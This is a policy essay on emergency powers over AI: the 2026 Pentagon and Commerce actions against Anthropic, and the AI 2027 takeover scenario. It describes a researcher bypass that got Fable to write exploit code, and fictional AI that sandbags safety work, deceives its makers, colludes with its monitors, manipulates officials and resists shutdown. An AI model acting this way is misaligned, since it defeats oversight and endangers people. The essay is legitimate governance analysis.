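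Securitization theory focuses on who believes a claim of threat. Trump said that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk. Agency heads acted on this within hours, and two appeals judges later accepted that Claude posed a security risk. Lin did not, largely because officials had behaved as if they didn't believe Anthropic was an enemy. To convince a court that there is an emergency, a speaker may therefore have to act as if there is one, which is harder than persuading subordinates.

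*Youngstown* played a small part in the case. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, but this was the only claim that Lin rejected against every defendant. *Youngstown* concerned Truman's takeover of private factories, whereas Trump was telling federal agencies what not to buy. Her ruling on the claim is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat an order to seize an AI model.

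### Contract terms and release gates

The dispute resembles variant C, in which the developer objects to deployment, since Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude was not ready for them. But a usage restriction, unlike a release gate, applies to a model the customer already has, and Hegseth did not ask anyone to skip a test. The Pentagon's own testing of new Claude models is much more like a release gate, and the dispute gave officials no reason to waive that testing.

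The timing also differed. Hegseth set the deadline himself after months of negotiation, and there was no spreading blackout. He also said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, whereas in variant C the president may want the one model that can find the intruders, so there may be no willing competitor.

The government never forced Anthropic to remove the two restrictions. It punished the company by refusing to buy from it. During an attack on the grid, that refusal would deprive the president of the model he wanted, so it would be useful only as a threat.

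The threat of designation is now more credible, though. A developer deciding that night whether to refuse would know that the D.C. Circuit left Anthropic's designation in force throughout a case that took months, and then upheld it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's warning that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Some developers would probably give in before any judge heard of the matter, and their agreement would look voluntary.

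Of Hegseth's two threats, only the one to invoke the Defense Production Act could have produced an unrestricted model. He never carried it out, so no court has decided whether the act lets the government override an AI developer's safety limits.

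## The June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline

The government issued its next order against Anthropic in June, while both of the company's lawsuits were still pending. The Commerce Department had decided that the safeguards on a new Claude model were too weak, whereas in February the Pentagon had wanted Claude with fewer restrictions. Within hours, nobody could use the new model or its more powerful counterpart.

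### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, blocked most requests that could help a hacker. Mythos blocked fewer, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person". That included Anthropic employees in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real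 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but said nothing about Fable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

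Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

### The reason for the order

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain how that might happen. The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model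 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. According to Harmonious Discourse, Anthropic denied refusing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

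Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them could write the same exploit, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, taking Fable offline did not deny China any capability described in the Amazon report. But Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, and its tests do not show what else the bypass might have unlocked. The government has not published its own evaluation.

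Officials may also have worried about who had access to Mythos. Semafor reported concern that Anthropic had given the model to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That would help explain why the letter covered Mythos, even though the Amazon report was about Fable's safeguards.

### How a letter can impose a license

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce controls the export of civilian technology with military uses, usually by publishing rules that apply to everyone. It can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

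The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". The other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, which applies to a short list of countries. Lutnick's requirement covered the whole world, including Britain and Canada.

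It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who handles Fable's weights probably receives the technology in this sense. But when a customer in Toronto types a question, the customer receives an answer, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

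The government could reply that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, since foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to it and train their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unpersuasive, because the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

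### What the statute exempts from review

Normally a company could ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code removes that option for export controls. It exempts functions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions that concern civil penalties.

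| Ordinary protection | Does it apply to an export control? |
|---|---|
| Public comment before a new rule | Not under the general statute, but the 2018 Act requires a comment period in the process for identifying emerging technologies |
| Formal agency hearing | Only before some civil penalties |
| Lawsuit claiming that the decision was arbitrary | No |
| Lawsuit claiming that officials plainly broke a clear command in the Act | Yes, but very hard to win |
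| Lawsuit claiming a constitutional violation | The exemption does not mention these |

The fourth row comes from a case in which Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese spinning mill over forced labor, which the owners denied. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, held that a court could still ask whether officials had exceeded their powers. A challenger must show an error extreme enough to violate a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the ruling that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". He added that judges should defer even more when a case involves national security.

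This standard weakens some of the best objections to the June letter. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support such a claim, so the old advice on remote access would not help a challenger much. The mill's owners also argued that a pending bill proved Commerce lacked the power it was using. Katsas answered that an unenacted bill creates no clear limit, and an argument based on the House bill on remote access would probably fail for the same reason.

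Objections based on the Act's text stand a better chance. The emerging-technology section applies to technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and requested an answer by 26 June. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). According to Harmonious Discourse, no written justification had appeared by the deadline.

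The same section also says the secretary "may not" control material that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects, which includes "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay treats this protection as missing from the export regulations, but it is in the section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code that Lutnick cited. No court has decided whether an AI model is informational material. Even if a court ruled that it is, Commerce could still use the military intelligence regulation.

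### The lawsuit that came too late

Anthropic did not sue, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. It may have thought a deal would be quicker. It also had good reason to avoid a long fight, because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter and the company had just filed confidentially to go public.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The legal technology company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It filed in federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that Legion then dropped the case. No judge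 therefore ruled on any of these questions.

A court would have had to rule unusually fast to affect the export controls, which ended after 18 days. Judge Pine took longer than that to rule on the steel seizure, as did Judge Lin on the orders against Anthropic. The lawsuit might have made the government act sooner, but talks had begun on the first day, so there is little reason to credit the lawsuit with the outcome.

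### Exception, grey hole or ordinary power?

Harmonious Discourse reads the letter as a Schmittian exception. It uses four tests from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought a command can fall so far short of law that it is not law at all. The letter singled out one company, its full reasons were secret, it demanded something Anthropic could not do, and it contradicted the voluntary review Trump had announced ten days earlier.

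Most of these criticisms are fair, though Anthropic could comply and did, at great cost. They show that the letter was bad law more than that anyone had suspended the law. Lutnick cited a statute, offered a way to apply for permission and threatened the penalties that Congress had provided. A Schmittian could call all this decoration, and since no judge blocked the order, nobody learned whether officials would have obeyed a ruling against it. The essay also overstates its case when it says that Congress had closed the courts in advance, because the spinning mill case left a narrow route to court.

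On another reading, Lutnick simply used a power that Congress had delegated. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* points out that the 2018 Act is permanent, so nobody had to declare an emergency. The Act also mentions individual notices. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's designation. But this reading explains the letter's form better than its scope, since Commerce left comparable models from other companies alone and published no technical threshold for which models were too dangerous.

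The grey-hole reading fits best, and it is compatible with the previous one. Congress delegated a power to act by letter and removed most of the means of checking how officials use it. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" that companies can hardly dispute. He thinks a formal licensing system would at least have published its reasons and allowed appeals.

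Posner and Vermeule's theory explains how the dispute ended. The government needed a legal basis that lawyers could defend, and after that it bargained. Rozenshtein noted that both sides wanted a quick settlement, and that Washington wanted one because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI companies. Public pressure is a less convincing explanation. Two days after the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the controls to end, but Fable stayed offline for another two weeks. In securitization theory's terms, they were an expert audience that rejected the threat claim, but Lutnick did not need their agreement.

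The order also changed behavior after it ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests, and the company promised the government expanded early access to future models. OpenAI, which had received no such letter, limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners on 26 June at the government's request. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a licensing term, and its use here supports the fear that a voluntary review can become a license in practice. Sacks, who had reportedly raised that fear with Trump in May, defended the export order in June.

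### Why stopping a model is easier than waiving its tests

The order tightened a restriction, whereas the president in the test case wants to lift one. It still shows how quickly one official can act on an AI model and how little an objector can do in the first two weeks. A waiver could be even harder to contest because there may be no plaintiff, whereas the shutdown hurt many paying customers, any of whom might have sued.

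A waiver is harder in other ways. Anthropic could obey the letter in an evening by switching off two models, but putting a model to work on the grid would need its engineers' help. The export statute lets Commerce forbid a transfer without a license, but it does not let Commerce excuse a developer from a state testing duty (variant B) or make an unwilling developer run its model (variant C). A president who relied on another statute would lose the exemption from review, which covers only functions under the 2018 Act.

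Variant A is the closest match. If an export control were itself the gate, Lutnick could lift it with another letter the same night. He took two weeks to let Mythos back because he was negotiating, and no procedure required the wait. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he wrote in his 26 June letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, which would make the letter an approval rather than a waiver. Without a published standard, nobody outside the talks can check whether it was an approval or a waiver.

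In variant C, the letter would be useful mainly as a threat. The president could warn a reluctant developer that its other models might need export licenses by morning. Restricting the model he wanted would be a mistake, because it would lock out the developer's foreign engineers on the night he needed them.

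## How AI takeover scenarios depict the waiving of safety checks

The June export order took a model offline over a gap in its safeguards. In *AI 2027*, the best-known AI takeover scenario, officials hear much stronger evidence of danger, but the model keeps running. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors.

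The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and a descendant of that model kills humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts the model down, and a small committee of humans keeps control.

AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess and says that neither ending is a recommendation. Even in 2025, its authors thought 2027 was only the single most likely year for such AI, and their median dates were later. They wrote the race ending first and then built the slowdown ending from the same starting point, so the two endings share one set of assumptions about law and should not count as two forecasts. The scenario cannot confirm a theory of emergency power, but it can show what well-informed people expect a government to do. Some officials have read it. Vice President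 JD Vance said he had, and when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know.

### Six decisions in *AI 2027*

| Decision | Reason given | Who decides, and how fast | Legal instrument | Who objects | Does the check return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use new models internally without British testing (spring 2027) | The agreement covers only external deployment | OpenBrain, with no wait | None | Nobody, because Britain does not know | No |
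| Release Agent-3-mini (July 2027) | Rivals are catching up | OpenBrain, a week after outside testing starts | None | Evaluators report serious danger | Partly, in 2028 |
| Keep using Agent-4 (race ending, October 2027) | China is two months behind | Oversight Committee, 6–4, within a month of the leak | None; a contract created the committee | Safety researchers, many in Congress, foreign governments | In name only |
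| Slow down (slowdown ending, October 2027) | Public pressure and fear of the model | The same committee, 6–4 | None | Those who want to race | Yes |
| Shut down rivals' projects (slowdown ending, November 2027) | Slowing down has narrowed OpenBrain's lead | The president, a few weeks later | Defense Production Act (DPA) | Nobody in court | No check waived; the merger lasts |
| Give AI control of weapons and factories (race ending, 2028) | China is said to be building new weapons | Military leaders and officials, over months | None named | A few skeptics, whom others ignore | No |

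In AI 2027, the July release of Agent-3-mini comes closest to skipping a release gate. OpenBrain gives the model to outside evaluators a week before launch. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can give amateurs detailed and apparently effective instructions. OpenBrain releases it anyway. In the story, terrorists cannot trick the model into helping them while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. The evaluators can report what they find but cannot stop the release, so nobody has to waive a check for it to go ahead. The real government was stricter in June 2026, when it issued an export order over a bypass that Anthropic called narrow. AI 2027 may underestimate how readily officials would stop a model, though one order is thin evidence.

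In the spring, OpenBrain goes ahead because no required safety check covers what it is doing. It has agreed to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment. Agent-2 and Agent-3 then work inside the company for months while the institute learns nothing about them. Most of the danger in 2027 comes from models that no customer can use. The real federal review has a similar gap, because its 30-day period comes before a release to trusted partners, and OpenBrain would never have released Agent-4 to any. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but Congress has not passed it.

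In *AI 2027*, a safety check returns in 2028, before OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) demonstrates that the model would always refuse malicious requests, and a footnote confirms that it would. The safety case is still useless because it examines only the users' goals, while the danger comes from Agent-5's own. Someone who checked only whether the next model was tested would conclude that the safeguard had been restored.

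### The vote on Agent-4

By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to some copies makes them better at certain safety tasks, as if they had been sabotaging that work before. Tools that read the model's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. But the tools give false alarms, and each result could have an innocent explanation.

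After learning of these results, OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo arguing that there is cause for concern, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee then votes to continue, which waives the safety check while appearing to tighten it. OpenBrain announces that it has made the AI more trustworthy, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear.

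AI 2027 would have reached its slowdown ending if two of the six committee members in the majority had voted the other way. The AI 2027 summary points out that the people who make this choice stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down. No rule specifies how they must respond to the evidence. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds the same gap in reality, with no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Schmitt's argument that nobody can list emergencies in advance has some force here. Even so, a company could commit beforehand to pausing a model whenever two independent tests suggested sabotage, and the committee would then have to justify an exception.

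### The missing plaintiffs

No court rules on any of the six decisions, and no state government takes part in them. Congress subpoenas officials and executives after the leak, but in the race ending the subpoenas do not change the vote. In December of that ending, the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5, so they come to rely on a system they might have investigated. In the slowdown ending, Congress passes payments for displaced workers.

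In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals ask for immediate regulation in July but fail because OpenBrain has the president's support, and they never sue. According to a footnote, cooperation from the companies' leaders makes the November use of the Defense Production Act "politically and legally possible". The leaders accept token payments for their companies' computing power, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure.

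Secrecy explains some of these absences. Only OpenBrain insiders, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Government access to real models has also been uneven. In spring 2026, CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, reportedly had no access to Mythos, although the National Security Agency did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

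In the story, the government acts mainly through its contract with OpenBrain. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, describes the government pushing AI companies into a "defense-contractor-like relationship" without fully nationalizing them. Officials use the contract to demand tighter security, then clearances for staff within two months, and finally the committee. This approach depends on the company's agreement, which OpenBrain always gives. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because Anthropic would not agree to the government's terms.

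A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog, run by the team that wrote *AI 2027*, argued more generally that scenarios "don't just test policies, they instantiate authority", because every concrete story implicitly settles who may decide and who may overrule them. The criticism is fair to *AI 2027*, which explains its assumptions about computing power in detail but leaves readers to infer most of its legal assumptions from what the characters do not do.

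### Which theory the story assumes

The race ending is closest to Posner and Vermeule's unbound executive. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", and hardly anyone worries about the law. But Posner and Vermeule expect public opinion to restrain a president, and in this ending it does not. By July, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve. By November most of the public supports negotiating with China, but the president continues the race. The slowdown ending fits their theory better, because public pressure is one of the committee's two reasons for stopping.

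Securitization theory explains the race vote more fully. The audience that matters is ten people, and the claim that a rival is close behind persuades them more than the claim that the AI itself is dangerous. In 2028 the speaker is now Agent-5, which tells American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop.

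Here, the AI system that people are supposed to be checking makes the claim of threat that leads them to waive the checks. None of the theories of emergency power was designed for this case. Schmitt asks who decides, and formally the committee and the president still do, but Agent-5 controls the evidence they see and keeps anything alarming from the committee. An intelligence agency can have similar influence over a president, but the president can ask a second agency. In the race ending, the older models that monitor Agent-5 can't provide that second opinion, because they are either obsolete or colluding with it.

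The DPA transfer depends on a bargain with the companies, though it resembles accommodation in that the president relies on a statute. It also produces a ratchet. The president merges the companies to protect a lead over China, and by the end a committee of executives and officials controls a superintelligence. The AI 2027 summary describes the committee as having "power over the fate of humanity". In the scenario, the committee uses this power in a way that is largely good for the world. Rossiter would have objected that nothing in the arrangement ends it.

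### Scenarios with different conditions

The AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has three closely matched rivals. Agent-4 accepts its shutdown in the slowdown ending, but in this story it does not "go down without a fight". The US government also reacts somewhat more competently. If a model can resist, a lawful order is not enough to switch it off. Closely matched companies would also have more to lose from a forced merger, so the president would probably find it harder to get the consent that the slowdown ending relies on.

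The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* offers five scenarios, each with two endings, and does not predict which will happen. Its researchers consulted experts and systematically varied the scenarios' assumptions. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Other scenarios involve competition between states, companies that accumulate power, or a rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves itself. A legislature that needs two years to pass a testing law could do so in Plateau but not in a takeoff that lasts months. The speed an author chooses therefore largely determines how much law matters in a scenario.

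The AI 2027 group has argued for a slower pace. In July 2026 it published a plan under which development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", under a verified agreement between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is partly meant to give governments more time to grapple with policy. Kokotajlo discussed the group's approach, which it calls "scenario scrutiny", on a Lawfare podcast. The approach tests a proposal by writing out in detail how it would work in practice. It could also be used to test a release gate, if the scenario included the lawsuits.

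### What tabletop exercises add

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the officials, executives or foreign governments in an imagined crisis and decide what to do as events unfold. It also drew on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work. The authors say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete. The scenario does not report what the players did about legal authority or how long they took.

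In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, ran a full-day exercise with government officials and participants from academia and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately start preparing for the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

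These exercises are weak evidence about emergency powers. A player who orders a seizure does not risk impeachment, a lawsuit or a ruined career. The organizers also set the timeline and choose the roles, and if nobody plays a judge, no court can block an order. A better test would run the same crisis with two groups of players, only one of which included a judge and a company with lawyers. The organizers could then compare how soon each president acted and how often anyone asked whether an order was lawful. A difference would show that the missing roles affect how the exercise unfolds, though not how a real president would behave.

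*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which abilities a government would need in four classes of severe scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. It rates whether a government would need a given ability, such as containing a deployed model, and whether the government could use that ability in time. In most cases, the government could not do so without preparation. Governments seemed better able to improvise in the biological and cyber scenarios, where existing institutions could take on part of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities rated, with no substitute for any of the 12.

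If that is right, officials could improvise in response to a cyberattack on the grid, but probably not in response to the discovery that Agent-4 is deceiving its makers. But Mengesha and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 abilities and rated each at most twice. They say they treat the results as tentative.

### A lawsuit in November 2027

The slowdown ending is better to test against real cases because it contains an order someone could challenge. Suppose the president issues the DPA orders on 1 November 2027, and one of the five companies refuses the token payment and sues the same day.

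The first difficulty is that the DPA might have lapsed by November 2027. It expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, so the slowdown ending depends on Congress having done so, although Congress plays no part in the November decision.

If the act is in force, much depends on how the president words the order. An earlier White House plan in the story is to "take trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain". That sounds like requisition, and Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* points out that the act no longer allows it. An order to sell computing time to OpenBrain ahead of other customers would be easier to defend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the act's powers over contracts and materials might support a single government-run project. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that a president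 could use the act to start a public cloud, which would need large numbers of AI chips. The Mercatus Center reads the act much more narrowly, arguing that past presidents used it for tangible shortages and that it did not authorize some parts of Biden's AI order.

According to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the act's main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI guardrails. Computing power is much more like steel than guardrails are, because it is a scarce physical resource that the government can ration. The order in the story may therefore have a stronger legal basis than Hegseth's threat against Anthropic had, as long as it rations computing time and leaves the buildings with their owners.

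The table below shows how long a judge would take to act. The last column multiplies each delay by 20 because the new model that OpenBrain trains after the slowdown makes research about 20 times as fast as it would be without AI.

| If the court moved as fast as in | Days | Date of the ruling | Research done by then, at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's California case, from filing to injunction | 17 | 18 November | About 11 months |
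| The steel seizure, first ruling | 21 | 22 November | About 14 months |
| The steel seizure, Supreme Court ruling | 55 | 26 December | About 3 years |

One lawsuit would still change little. The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, against about 10 percent for its Chinese rival. If the five companies contribute equally, each supplies six percentage points, so a single holdout would leave OpenBrain with 44 percent. If all five sued and a judge froze the transfers, OpenBrain would stay at 20 percent, twice its rival's share instead of five times. In the story, OpenBrain has lost its lead by December and uses the fivefold advantage to regain it by February. A freeze lasting until Christmas could therefore leave the safer American models behind a Chinese system that is itself misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

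Creating the Oversight Committee would face no such delay, because OpenBrain agrees to it. The vote to keep using Agent-4 would not be delayed either, because it breaks no statute the story mentions and the people it endangers could not easily show a court a specific injury. A state attorney general might sue if OpenBrain had published a safety framework that covered internal use and then ignored it. But Agent-4 speeds up research about 50 times, so even an injunction granted in 17 days would come after more than two years' worth of progress at the normal pace.

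In this comparison, the law obstructs the slowdown ending, in which humanity survives, more than the race ending, in which it dies. This is because the slowdown requires the president to take something from companies that could sue, while the race only requires OpenBrain to carry on.

The authors would probably reply that the law moves too slowly to matter, so they were right to leave it out. That is hard to dispute for the research done in the autumn of 2027, but less convincing for the merger. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that the Pentagon's plans risked "a massive legal fight", and Anthropic later sued. But in June the company negotiated over the export order instead, so the assumption that companies would cooperate is plausible too. The government and the companies have also talked about closer ties. Transformer's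 *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that senior officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of giving up shares voluntarily.

Companies can benefit from being able to sue even if they never do. In the slowdown ending, the rivals' leaders receive places in OpenBrain's new leadership in return for their support, and several of them end up on the committee that controls the superintelligence. If the president could simply have taken their computers, he would have had less reason to give them anything, and a different group would have held that power.

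The reply is weakest for the factories of 2028. The United States creates special economic zones "where AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". This is probably the largest waiver in the story, and "AI 2027" names no law that permits it. Factories take months to build, and judges have often ruled within weeks in urgent cases. Factories also need land, water and electricity, so neighbors, landowners and states could show the kind of injury that people worried about Agent-4 could not. By then, however, most senior officials would be relying on Agent-5 for advice, and the government's evidence that the factories were urgent would also come from Agent-5.
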